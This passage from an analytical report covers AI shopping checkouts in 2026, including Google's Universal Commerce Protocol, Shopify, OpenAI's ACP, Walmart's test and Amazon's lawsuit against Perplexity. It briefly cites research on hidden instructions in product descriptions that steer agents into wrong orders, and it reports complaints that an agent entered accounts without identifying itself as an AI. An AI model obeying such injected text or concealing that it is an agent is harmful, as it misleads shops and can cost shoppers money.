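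The retailer's software may also miss abandoned purchases. Aimerce's *Google just built a checkout layer on top of your store*, a vendor's newsletter, describes this problem for Shopify merchants who use the email service Klaviyo. Klaviyo receives completed orders from Shopify's servers, so emails after a purchase still work. But it relies on a script on the shop's web pages to detect when someone starts a checkout. A shopper in Gemini never loads those pages, so nothing triggers the automatic reminder.

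The loss is smaller than it may seem, because a retailer also can't identify or contact someone who leaves its own site without logging in or typing an email address. Retailers lose the most with returning customers, whom they would normally have recognised.

### How identity linking works

Identity linking lets a retailer recognise these customers by connecting their account at the shop to the platform. It uses OAuth, a common standard for giving one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. OAuth calls each permission a scope. In the August version of the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability*, it works as follows:

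1. Google sends the shopper to the retailer's login page with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The shopper logs in and agrees.
3. The retailer sends Google a temporary code, which Google exchanges for an access token.
4. Google includes the token in later requests, so the retailer knows whose account they concern.
5. If the shopper unlinks the account in Google, Google must tell the retailer to cancel the token.

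Google recommends letting shoppers link an existing account, or create one from their Google profile, without leaving Google. This is easier for the shopper and may bring the retailer more account holders, but it removes a visit to the retailer's site.

After linking, data can pass both ways:

- The retailer can send Google the shopper's loyalty status, saved payment methods, profile details and orders. UCP recommends that it send only what the transaction needs.
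- Google sends the token, which lets the retailer add the purchase to the customer's history. If the shopper opens a new account through Google, the retailer also gets details from their Google profile.

Linking also lets the retailer identify a customer who clicks "Buy now" and then abandons the cart, because Google includes the token from the moment it opens a checkout. The retailer may already have that customer's email address and permission to use it.

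The main benefit for shoppers is loyalty pricing. The Universal Commerce Protocol's Loyalty Extension, part of the August release, covers member prices, free delivery, membership tiers and a forecast of the points a purchase will earn. In one example, a club member gets 15% off a $10 T-shirt and free delivery, so the total should be $8.50. The published total is $6.51 because the example sets delivery to zero and then also subtracts the $1.99 delivery charge.

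Shoppers cannot spend points through this extension. UCP leaves that to payment methods or a future capability. The shop must not reveal full membership numbers to the platform, but it can show a masked version, such as the last four digits, once it has verified the member.

Retailers on Google could not yet use most of this in early October, when Google's integration hub still listed identity linking as "coming soon".

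### What should be "hidden in the consent screen"

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised identity linking in a letter to Pichai on 3 February. Warren (2026) wrote that, according to UCP's documentation, the ability to choose which retailer data the agent receives "should be hidden in the consent screen shown to the user".

The quoted words appear in the January specification, but with a different subject. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability* (2026) states that "the scope complexity" should be hidden, and that users should see one general line, such as "Allow [platform] to manage checkout sessions", instead of a separate row for each action.

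The six actions were getting, creating, updating, deleting, cancelling and completing a checkout session. A single scope covered them all, so there was no choice between them for a screen to hide from shoppers. The actions are also not types of retailer data. Warren's reading of the passage is therefore wrong, although one can still object that shoppers had to accept all six actions or none.

The sentence just before it is more troubling because it has platforms ask users for every scope UCP could require, even those the shop does not support. This made little difference in January, when the specification listed only one scope, but it would have mattered more as UCP added others.

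The wording changed during the year:

| Text | What the platform requests | What the shopper sees |
|---|---|---|
| UCP, January | Every scope UCP could require | One general line |
| Google's guide, June | Permission to manage checkouts | One bundled screen |
| UCP, August | Only the scopes it intends to use | Related scopes, grouped "intelligibly" |
| Google's guide, August | Permission to manage checkouts and read order data | One bundled screen |

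The January wording was still on the Universal Commerce Protocol's website in May. The August version fixes the more serious problem by forbidding platforms from requesting more scopes than they need.

In the June version of its guide, Google asked retailers for one scope and suggested the text "Allow Google to manage your checkout sessions". By August it had added a scope for reading order data but had not changed the suggested text. A retailer that copied this text would not be telling shoppers that Google can read their orders. Google does not specify which orders it will read, but they might include orders placed directly with the retailer, since UCP gives "full order history" as an example of what linking can give access to.

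The text is only an example, and a retailer that runs its own consent screen can write clearer wording. Still, Google's August guide supports Warren's concern about informed consent more than the sentence she quoted does.

### Lost visits against extra sales

A visit to a retailer's site can earn the retailer money beyond the purchase the visitor came to make. Brands pay large retailers to promote their products there, and some visitors add a second item to the cart. The retailer gets neither kind of income from a native checkout on Google. Whether this matters depends on how many of the buyers would otherwise have come to the retailer's site.

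Suppose, using invented figures, that a shop makes $30 on each suitcase and another $5 from adverts and add-ons when the buyer visits its site. If it sells 100 suitcases through Google, each sale it would not otherwise have made is worth $30, and each sale that moved from its own site costs it $5. The shop makes more money overall if at least 15 of the 100 sales are extra.

The shop may also lose later purchases, because customers get used to starting their shopping at Google. If that costs it another $15 for each customer who moved, it needs more than 40 extra sales. Later purchases by the new customers would lower that number.

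The balance differs between retailers. Walmart sells a lot of advertising on its site, which may be one reason it prefers shoppers to pay there. Gap mainly sells its own brands and has less advertising income to lose. But Target accepts purchases in Gemini despite its large advertising business, so advertising income alone does not explain what retailers choose. With cart transfer, shoppers still visit the retailer's site, although some may give up when they have to switch sites.

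No retailer appears to have published how many of its sales through Google would not have happened otherwise. Google's Analytics tab can't show this, because it covers only purchases made through Google. A retailer could estimate the number by turning on native checkout for half of a group of similar products and comparing the two halves' total sales across all channels. This test might overestimate the extra sales if shoppers switched from products without native checkout to products with it.

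## Shopify's part, and its arrangements with Google and Microsoft

Shopify is a Canadian company that sells software for running a shop, including the website, the checkout and, for most orders, the card processing. Its merchants range from one-person businesses to large brands. More than 14% of American online retail goes through its systems, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Credits AI for 34% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026* (2026).

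Shopify earns much more from its merchants' orders than from software subscriptions. In the second quarter of 2026, subscriptions brought in $802 million, while payments and other services for merchants brought in $2.78 billion. Where a sale takes place therefore matters less to Shopify than whether the order and the payment go through its systems.

Shopify wanted a part in writing UCP partly because many of its merchants sell things that don't fit a simple purchase with one item, one address and one card. If an AI company had written the standard alone, it might have planned only for simple purchases, and those merchants would have had to stay out or drop some of their rules.

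### Why the standard has a small core and many extensions

Ilya Grigorik, a Shopify engineer, set out the company's reasoning on its engineering blog. He argued that every shop's checkout is different. Payment options can depend on what is in the cart and where the buyer lives. Shops have rules about which discounts a customer can combine. Delivery may mean one parcel, several shipments, collection in person or a subscription.

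Grigorik's answer was to keep the core small and leave the rest to extensions. Even delivery is an extension, so the core of a checkout has no fields for it. In another of his examples, a loyalty company publishes an extension for points and a shop adopts it. Shoppers can then redeem points in assistants that support the extension.

An assistant's developers are more likely to support an extension for delivery slots than one for a single florist's gift wrap. Grigorik relies on the handoff to the shop's own page for cases the assistant can't handle. For a Shopify merchant, that page is Shopify's checkout, so Shopify keeps its role even when the assistant doesn't support an extension.

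Shopify's Checkout Kit was also the basis for UCP's embedded checkout. Shopify had run the tool for years to show its checkout inside other companies' apps.

In January, Shopify promised in *The agentic commerce platform* (2026) that shoppers would be able to choose how often a subscription renews and accept final-sale or pre-order terms in the chat. But Google excludes all three kinds of sale from native checkout.

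### How Agentic Storefronts works

Merchants control their sales through AI assistants in Agentic Storefronts, a part of Shopify's admin, the website where they manage their shops. Shopify launched it on 10 December 2025 with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Copilot (Shopify, 2025). The wider rollout on 24 March 2026 covered ChatGPT, Copilot, AI Mode and Gemini, according to the website RoboRhythms.

Suppose a merchant makes a harness for French bulldogs:

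1. The merchant enters the product in Shopify as usual.
2. Shopify adds it to Shopify Catalog, its database of products, where AI models categorise it, add detail and put the data into a standard form.
3. When a shopper asks an assistant for a harness that fits a French bulldog, the assistant searches Catalog.
4. The shopper buys in the assistant or on the merchant's site, depending on the assistant.
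5. The order appears in the merchant's admin with its other orders.

Since May, merchants have also been able to see which queries their products rank for and get advice on improving their data, according to Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026).

Shopify's *How agentic commerce works* explains that without Catalog, either an assistant would have to copy product details from web pages, which may give it old prices, or the merchant would have to send a separate data feed to each assistant. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said in August that AI searches that use Catalog lead to purchases twice as often as those that use copied data. He did not say how Shopify made the comparison. Assistants that use Catalog may also make buying easier in other ways, so the better data may not explain the whole difference.

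The route and the place of payment differ between assistants:

| Assistant | How product data arrive | Where the shopper pays |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Shopify Catalog | On the merchant's checkout |
| Copilot | Shopify Catalog | In Copilot |
| AI Mode and Gemini | Shopify Catalog, according to Shopify, but Google also requires a Merchant Center account | On Google or on the merchant's site |

Reports differ on where ChatGPT purchases are completed. The trade site The Keyword reported that purchases on a phone finish inside the ChatGPT app, while on a computer the merchant's site opens in a new tab. RoboRhythms wrote that all purchases finish on the merchant's storefront. Both could be right if the phone app shows the merchant's page inside the app. Few Shopify merchants went live with OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout.

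Merchants pay no extra transaction fee for orders from assistants, The Keyword reported, but their usual subscription and card fees still apply.

Shops that use other software can take part through the Agentic plan, which Shopify announced in January and opened to the public with the March rollout. They list their products in Catalog and reach the same assistants without a Shopify store. The blog post *Does Shopify's "Agentic Storefronts" Feature Cost Extra?* describes the plan as free. Shopify can still benefit, because more products make Catalog more useful to assistants, and it can earn money on any payments it processes.

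Developers of smaller agents can also use Catalog. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* offers them tools to search Catalog, fill carts, open checkouts and track orders. Shopify says all its merchants' shops can already handle UCP requests, so a new agent can connect to millions of shops without a separate deal with each.

### The arrangement with Google

Shopify said the luggage maker Monos and the clothing brands Gymshark and Everlane would "soon" sell directly in AI Mode and Gemini. By the time the Agentic plan opened to the public, "select brands" were selling there, according to The Keyword, which did not give a number. Many more Shopify merchants joined with Universal Cart in October.

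Merchants manage these sales from Shopify's admin, but Google's conditions still apply. If someone buys a Monos suitcase through native checkout and Monos processes cards with Shopify Payments, Shopify still earns its fee but loses the chance to have the shopper pay with its own wallet, Shop Pay.

### How Copilot Checkout works

In Copilot Checkout, as in Google's native checkout, the shopper pays without leaving the assistant and the seller remains the merchant of record. The seller's existing systems handle fraud checks, tax and delivery. Shopify named the shoe brand Keen and the jewellery brand Pura Vida as early sellers, and MediaPost's *Shopify, Google Co-Develop Agentic Shopping Standard* added the baby clothes brand Kyte Baby.

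Microsoft describes three ways for a merchant to join through a partner:

| Partner | How the merchant joins | What the partner does |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Automatically, with controls in Shopify's admin | Supplies the product data and the checkout |
| PayPal | Connects its product list and cart to PayPal | Deals with the agent and processes the payment, while the merchant's system confirms prices and delivery |
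| Stripe | Signs up for Stripe's Agentic Commerce Suite | Starts the payment with a token, so the agent never sees the card details |

Only English-language merchants selling to American buyers in dollars are eligible. Automatic enrolment saves small shops work, but a merchant may be selling in Copilot without having decided to. A merchant that prefers shoppers to visit its own site has to find the setting and change it.

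Microsoft also tells merchants to prepare their product data for UCP. Like Google, it asks them to mark which products qualify for native checkout, for example. Retailers may therefore be able to reuse some of their work for Google in Copilot.

Microsoft has not published sales figures for Copilot Checkout. Its page for merchants cites an 84% rise in revenue per visit from AI and an 800% rise in AI traffic around Black Friday, but these figures describe AI-assisted shopping in general and date from August and November 2025, before Copilot Checkout opened. The Keyword reported that thousands of Shopify merchants were selling through Copilot, but enrolment is automatic, so the number of merchants is weak evidence of how much people buy there.

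### How many orders come from AI assistants

Shopify has published growth rates for orders from AI, but not the number of orders. The rates also have different starting points:

| Date of the figure | Growth in AI orders | Compared with | Total sales in the latest reported quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 11 times | January 2025 | $92.0 billion |
| January 2026 | 14 times | January 2025 | $92.0 billion |
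| August 2026 | 3 times | Second quarter of 2025 | $116 billion |
| November 2026 | 3.3 times | Third quarter of 2025 | $119.1 billion |

PYMNTS's *Shopify President* gives the 2025 figure, and TBPN Digest's *Shopify's Harley Finkelstein* (2026) gives the January one. The fall from 14 to about 3 does not show that growth collapsed, because the larger numbers start from January 2025, when very few people shopped this way. The later ones compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, after AI orders had already grown severalfold.

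*Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026) noted that Shopify called the base for its latest figure small but did not quantify it. Shopify could reasonably call either 0.1% or 1% of sales small, but the two would lead to very different totals. Suppose that AI orders rose 3.3-fold and the average order stayed the same size. If AI orders were 0.1% of sales in the third quarter of 2025, or $92 million, they would have reached about $304 million, or 0.25% of sales, a year later. If they were 1%, they would have reached about $3 billion, or 2.5%.

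Even in the second case, AI orders would account for only about $2.1 billion of the $27 billion growth in total sales. Jeff Hoffmeister, Shopify's chief financial officer, described any boost to online shopping from AI as "upside to our underlying growth story", although the title of Retail TouchPoints' article suggests that Shopify credited AI with its 34% revenue growth.

The figures also appear to count every order that Shopify attributes to an AI search, including those from people who click through to a merchant's website, so they aren't a measure of purchases made inside assistants. Many shoppers evidently still visit the merchant's website, since half of all visits from AI begin on a product page, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Shopify Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

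### What Shopify stands to gain or lose

Shopify benefits if no single assistant dominates. A merchant might build its own connection to one assistant, but is more likely to pay another company to do it if it has to reach five. Finkelstein told investors that Shopify becomes "an even more critical partner" as commerce fragments.

UCP partly works against this interest, because a common standard also makes it easier for merchants and rival software companies to connect without Shopify. But Shopify has opened only the protocol. It still runs the checkout and owns Catalog, which Finkelstein called one of its most important assets for years to come.

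Shopify also wants assistants to accept Shop Pay, which saves a shopper's card and address for use at many shops. Shop Pay handled about $29 billion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly a third of all sales through Shopify, and its volume grew 53% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. UCP allows a shop to offer both Shop Pay and Google Pay, since each is a payment handler, but the assistant must also support them. Google's native checkout requires Google Pay. The Keyword described Shop Pay in Copilot as "launching soon".

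Shopify also learns who the shopper is through the wallet. Agents that use Catalog can let people sign in with their Shop account and then recommend products based on their past purchases. If shoppers pay with an assistant's wallet instead, Shopify may still process the card, but the assistant's owner is better placed to recognise them at the next shop.

Small shops matter to Shopify because they make up most of its customers and can rarely build a UCP connection themselves. Finkelstein argued that AI search helps small shops because an assistant can look for a car seat that fits three across the back of a sedan, while a search engine mainly matches "car seat". As evidence, he said 75% of AI orders in the second quarter came from outside Shopify's 100 largest product categories. That figure is hard to interpret because he did not give the share for ordinary orders in his prepared remarks,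 and because large brands also sell products in small categories.

Shopping through AI assistants could also weaken Shopify's position. If an assistant shows the product, answers questions and takes the payment, a merchant has less reason to pay for a well-designed website. The Agentic plan already lets a brand reach shoppers through Shopify without having a store there. Stripe and PayPal also compete with Shopify as intermediaries by offering merchants another way into Copilot.

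Merchants have so far shown little sign of giving up their websites. Visits from traditional search to Shopify stores have grown 1.3 times in two years and still make up about a third of all visits. Finkelstein also says that brands are moving to Shopify because it settles how they will sell through AI, although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

The danger to Shopify depends on which of its services merchants replace. If a merchant gives up its website but still sends orders through Shopify, Shopify loses part or all of a subscription, and subscriptions are only about a fifth of its revenue. If the merchant also moves its orders and payments to Stripe or PayPal, Shopify loses most of its income from that shop.

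## Competing checkouts from OpenAI and Amazon

When Google announced UCP in January 2026, ChatGPT and Copilot already had checkouts of their own, and Amazon was suing the AI search company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site. Each company wanted purchases to finish in its own interface, but the interface is only one of four things a company can control when an agent shops. ChatGPT's checkout divided them as follows:

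| Control over | What it decides | Who had it in ChatGPT's checkout |
|---|---|---|
| The interface | Which products the shopper sees and where they press "Buy" | OpenAI |
| The payment | Which cards the shopper can use and who processes the money | OpenAI collected the card details, and the shop's payment processor charged the card |
| The product data | Whose record of prices, sizes and stock the assistant uses | The shop supplied it, and OpenAI chose what to show |
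| Admission | Whether an outside agent may buy from the shop at all | The shop, which could decline any order |

During 2026, OpenAI gave control of the checkout page back to retailers but kept control of the conversation in which people choose what to buy. Amazon fought over whether AI agents could access its store at all, because an agent without access can't take over any other part of shopping there.

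### How ACP compares with UCP

ACP, the standard behind ChatGPT's checkout, has much the same core as UCP. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, a merchant builds five endpoints, which are web addresses that ChatGPT uses to create, look up, update, complete or cancel a checkout session. The merchant replies with the items, prices, tax, delivery options and the session's status.

In OpenAI's example, a shopper in San Francisco buys an item for $3. The shop adds 30 cents of tax and $1 for standard delivery, for a total of $4.30. The shopper then switches to express delivery, which costs $5. ChatGPT sends only the identifier of the new delivery option, and the shop returns a total of $8.30. When the shopper clicks "Buy", ChatGPT sends the payment data, and the shop charges the card and creates the order.

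OpenAI's document covers the version of September 2025, which has four statuses: not ready for payment, ready for payment, completed and cancelled. None of them matches UCP's `requires_escalation`, which a shop uses to send the shopper to its own page. The main differences between the two standards are these:

| | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent finds out what a shop supports | A public file, still only a proposal | A profile at a fixed address on the shop's site |
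| Updating a checkout | ChatGPT can send only what has changed | The platform resends everything |
| Payment | A token for one shop and one amount | Whatever the shop's payment handlers specify |
| Governance | OpenAI and Stripe as founding maintainers | A council that includes Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair |
| Fees | OpenAI charged merchants a "small fee" per purchase | Google has not said what, if anything, retailers pay in Universal Cart |

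The largest gap is in discovery. AI companies have no automatic way yet to find the shops that use the Agentic Commerce Protocol, so its website tells those that want to adopt the standard to write to Stripe. The April 2026 version proposes a file at `/.well-known/acp.json`, much like a UCP profile. Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, reports on its page *ACP* that a search on 5 October found no shop or platform publishing one. This made little difference to ChatGPT, because merchants applied to OpenAI and sent it their product data. A new company with an agent would find it harder to get started.

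ACP gives the assistant's owner a larger role in payment than UCP, under which the wallet holds the card details and the platform only forwards a token. ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card that OpenAI already had on file. OpenAI passes the card details to the shop's payment company, and the shop receives a token that works only for that shop and amount. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, payment companies can connect to OpenAI directly, as can merchants that store card numbers themselves and meet the card industry's strictest level of assessment. Other merchants need a compatible processor. The first was Stripe, which helped write the standard.

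The fee was specific to Instant Checkout, and other assistants that adopted ACP could charge a different fee or none. OpenAI did not publish the rate in its announcement. It promised that the fee would not influence ChatGPT's results and that Instant Checkout items would get no preference. But in the same announcement, OpenAI listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors for ranking merchants that sell the same product, which gave those merchants a reason to join.

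The two standards have moved closer together. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* describes UCP as covering the larger shopping process and ACP as a way to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT, which was a fair summary in January. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists carts, product catalogues, order updates and account access through OAuth among ACP's parts. Stripe also names Meta as a third creator of ACP, and both companies sit on UCP's Tech Council.

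### What a shop can reuse

A shop can support both standards with the same underlying systems, because it has to look up prices, check stock and calculate tax in the same way whichever assistant sends the request. Both standards express amounts in cents and make the shop responsible for the totals. Most of the extra work is translating messages, such as turning UCP's `ready_for_complete` into ACP's `ready_for_payment`. Nvidia has published sample code for retailers that covers both standards, according to xpay's *ACP*.

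Payment is harder to share, because Google's checkout requires Google Pay while OpenAI's ACP uses its own kind of token. Google and OpenAI each run their own approval process, so a shop that wants to use both has to apply, test and wait twice.

Product data is the easiest part for retailers to supply to both UCP and ACP. By March 2026, Target and Wayfair, which had helped write UCP, and Best Buy and The Home Depot, which had endorsed it, were sending product data to ChatGPT through ACP.

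### What Walmart tested

Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in November 2025. In March 2026 Daniel Danker, the executive who oversees product and design, told Wired that shoppers were a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Goodwin, in *Walmart*. Danker called the in-chat experience "unsatisfying" and said that Walmart was moving away from it.

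Danker blamed the limit of one item per purchase. Walmart's customers fill a cart over several days, adding peanut butter in the app, then aluminium foil, then a birthday present on the website. Many already had things in their Walmart cart when they found something in ChatGPT, and they feared that separate purchases would arrive in five boxes. Someone who bought a television also got no reminder to add the cable.

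The products that sold fit this explanation. PPC Land reported that vitamins and protein supplements were among the top sellers, particularly with people who had asked ChatGPT about weight-loss drugs and learned they should eat more nutrients. Other successful products were expensive enough to avoid the extra charges on small orders. Car products, beauty, home management, hardware and tools made up more than half of the orders. Most of these products make sense to buy individually.

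PPC Land also read the result as a sign that shoppers did not trust a payment form inside a chatbot. That may be so, but Danker's quoted remarks are about split baskets, and Walmart published nothing that would distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the comparison can show

The figure of one third is not a measurement of what happens when a retailer moves the "Buy" button into a chat. The two groups differed in several ways:

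- The products may have been different. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes the lower rate as applying to the selection sold inside the chatbot, and the higher one to products that required a click.
- The shoppers were probably different too. Someone who bothers to click through to a shop is often closer to buying than someone who is still reading the chat.
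- On the website, shoppers could add other items, and regular customers had their saved address and card.

None of the reports mentions Walmart assigning shoppers to the two routes at random, which would have evened out differences between the two groups of shoppers. Walmart also did not publish the two rates or the number of shoppers they were based on.

The result also depends on whom Walmart counted. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a coffee grinder in ChatGPT. If the chat has a buy button, 20 of them buy the grinder, a conversion rate of 2%. If it has a link to the shop's website instead, 300 people click and 18 buy, which is 6% of the visitors. The website's rate is three times as high, but the shop sells two fewer grinders. Walmart has not said whether it calculated its rates this way.

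Walmart's decision to give up the checkout is better evidence than its ratio, because the company could see its total sales and profits. Etsy, which had put millions of items into Instant Checkout, told Modern Retail that it did not see a large volume of sales either, although ChatGPT was sending useful traffic to its site.

Walmart had a similar experience with traffic. Danker said ChatGPT brought in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because heavy ChatGPT users tend not to be typical Walmart shoppers. ChatGPT could therefore be valuable to a retailer even though few people paid inside it.

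### How OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout

In early March 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout because people used ChatGPT to research products but rarely to buy them. OpenAI confirmed the change on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It wrote that the first version of Instant Checkout had not offered enough flexibility, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

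Instant Checkout lacked many features that retailers had asked for. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer gave Modern Retail a list that included live stock levels, coupons, customer data, loyalty schemes and in-store collection. OpenAI was also unprepared for sales tax, privacy rules, fraud detection and keeping stock levels up to date, according to a report by The Information that Morton relays in *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT” Just Months After Instant Checkout*.

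Morton also relays a report in The Information, based on unnamed people at Shopify, that only about a dozen of Shopify's more than one million merchants had built what they needed to take orders in ChatGPT. Lumar cites a February 2026 count of roughly 30 merchants by the research company Forrester. Both counts are second-hand, but they are compatible because Forrester's includes merchants outside Shopify.

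Etsy and Walmart alone offered millions of items, so the number of merchants is a poor measure of how many products were for sale. The small number mainly shows that OpenAI did not connect many shops. The low sales at Etsy and Walmart are evidence that shoppers were not very interested either.

### The move to retailers' apps

OpenAI's replacement is the ChatGPT app, a retailer's own software that runs inside the conversation. OpenAI (2025) had already announced a Target app in November that would let shoppers buy several items at once and choose between delivery and collection. Lowe's, Instacart and the car dealer CarMax also have apps, and Sephora announced one in March. In several of these apps, including Lowe's and Instacart's, the shopper still pays on the retailer's website.

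Walmart's ChatGPT app contains Sparky, the shopping assistant Walmart already used on its own site. Shoppers log in to Walmart inside ChatGPT and pay through Walmart, and their cart syncs across the chat, the Walmart app and the website. Danker compared it to the Walmart store travelling to wherever the customer is. Walmart planned to add Sparky to Gemini a month later and was talking to Anthropic about its Claude assistant, according to The Paypers.

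Sparky fixes the split baskets, but Danker admitted that it was slow and gave poor answers often enough for some customers to dismiss it. Walmart says that Sparky's users spend about 35% more per order than other shoppers. This doesn't show that Sparky makes anyone spend more, because people who plan a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help.

Shopify's merchants got a simpler arrangement. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reported that Shopify had emailed them on 11 March to say buyers would soon complete purchases "inside ChatGPT". Two weeks later, Mani Fazeli, a Shopify vice-president, said in OpenAI's announcement that people pay in the merchant's online store, which opens in a browser within the app. Reports therefore differed on where these purchases finish.

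### Whether the Walmart result tells against UCP

OpenAI chose to restrict checkout to one item, although ACP did not require this. An ACP checkout request takes a list of items, as a UCP request does. ACP could therefore have supported a multi-item cart, which OpenAI had promised in September 2025. Walmart's result is no reason to prefer either standard.

Walmart's comparison counts against the native checkout that Google launched in February, which had the same design as Instant Checkout, a buy button on a product in a conversation. A shopper with a half-full Walmart cart would have had the same reason to avoid it. Cart transfer is closer to the route that did better in the comparison, because the shopper pays on the retailer's site.

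UCP's cart function, which arrived in April, solves part of the problem by letting a shopper order several items from one retailer together. But Danker's customers were worried about items already in their Walmart cart, and a cart on Google does not contain those. To combine the two carts, the retailer has to recognise the shopper, which in early December still took a cart transfer and a login. Sparky recognises shoppers by having them log in at the start.

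By contrast, Microsoft has published internal data showing 53% more purchases within 30 minutes when Copilot was part of a shopping trip, according to PPC Land. The figure compares people who used an assistant with people who did not, and does not show where they paid. Neither company has run the test that would answer the question for UCP: randomly assigning shoppers to pay in the assistant or on the website, with the same products and a multi-item cart in both.

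### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI kept working on shopping after March, first on product search and later on payment again. On 10 November it opened Business Hub, where companies can manage their ChatGPT listings, including catalogues, prices and stock. A separate feature, Business Agents, answers questions about a company's goods and is limited to some American businesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

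Three days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, pay for things. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how the agent prepares the purchase and the shopper then reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent gets a payment token instead of the card number. At first only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use the wallet. OpenAI expects people to delegate more to their agents over time.

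Instant Checkout required each shop to build a connection to ChatGPT, and very few did. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) instead describes a payment that shops can accept with the systems they already have. This removes the obstacle that kept Shopify's merchants out, but purchases now depend on shops not blocking agents. OpenAI notes that websites must not block agents by accident and that fraud checks must be able to recognise purchases by agents, but some retailers block agents on purpose.

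### Amazon's agents and everyone else's

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had 300 million users and drove $12 billion in sales in 2025, according to PPC Land. Amazon has also tested Buy For Me, an agent that buys from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Small businesses complained that Amazon was using their product data without consent, and that this led to problems with prices and deliveries.

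Amazon is much stricter about outside agents on its own site. It tried to block Perplexity's agent by technical means, then demanded in writing that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025. Morton reports that eBay banned unauthorised buying agents in its user agreement in January 2026 while testing an agent of its own. Walmart chose the opposite policy. Danker said that Walmart did not want to block anything over a hypothetical concern, as long as orders were accurate and did not lead to shocking bills or a flood of customer service calls.

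### The case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that users can tell to find and buy something on Amazon through their own accounts. Amazon complained that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. It argued that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

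The case has gone back and forth:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sues in a federal court in California |
| 9 March 2026 | The court temporarily bans Perplexity's agent from Amazon |
| By 17 March | The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspends the ban during the appeal |
| 4 August | The appeals court lifts the ban |
| 18 August | Amazon asks for a rehearing |
| 10 September | The appeals court refuses |

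The two courts disagreed about whose permission matters. The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found Amazon likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity, even if the account holders had. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out this reasoning.

The appeals court concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, with Comet as a tool, much like any browser. Comet takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for moving around the site. EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On* notes that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. On the court's view, it hardly matters whether Amazon authorised Perplexity, because Perplexity is not the one accessing the site.

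WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) identifies this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the law applies to AI agents. But the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws, and nobody had reported a final judgment by early December. The reasoning also depends on how Comet works, so a court might rule differently on an agent that opens Amazon's pages from its maker's own servers. The court did not order Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon can keep trying to block them by technical means.

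### Amazon's reasons and its critics

Amazon's main argument is that a website's owner should set the terms for agents that enter it. In its request for a rehearing, it warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" that website owners are best placed to guard against, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The research on hidden instructions in product descriptions gives this some support, since a manipulated agent with access to someone's account could order the wrong thing and leave Amazon to deal with the complaint. Shops also have more trouble finding out what went wrong when an agent does not identify itself.

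Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools from competition and to "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because brands pay to reach people and an agent may skip the adverts. Small shops also made much the same complaint about Amazon's own Buy For Me, which weakens Amazon's argument about consent.

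The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected for a different reason, arguing that users operate the tool and that Perplexity itself does not access Amazon's computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

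The critics make a strong case against using the computer fraud law, which is a poor tool for deciding how customers may shop. Amazon's complaint about disguised agents is harder to dismiss, because a shop can accept that its customers use agents and still want to know when it is dealing with one.

UCP offers a way to address that complaint, because agents that use it identify themselves and shops can still refuse them. This may be why Amazon joined the standard's Tech Council in April 2026, while the appeal was still pending. A seat on the council does not oblige Amazon to accept orders through UCP. Amazon could also use the standard to let Buy For Me order from shops that have agreed to it.

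The August ruling gives a retailer that wants to know which of its customers are agents more reason to accept them through UCP than it had while the ban was in force. If a shop rejects an agent that has identified itself through UCP, the shopper may turn to an agent like Comet, which uses the shop's ordinary website and may not identify itself.

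## In what sense the standard is open

The companies behind UCP call it an open standard, as OpenAI and Stripe do with ACP. The word can mean at least four things here:

- Anyone may read and copy the text.
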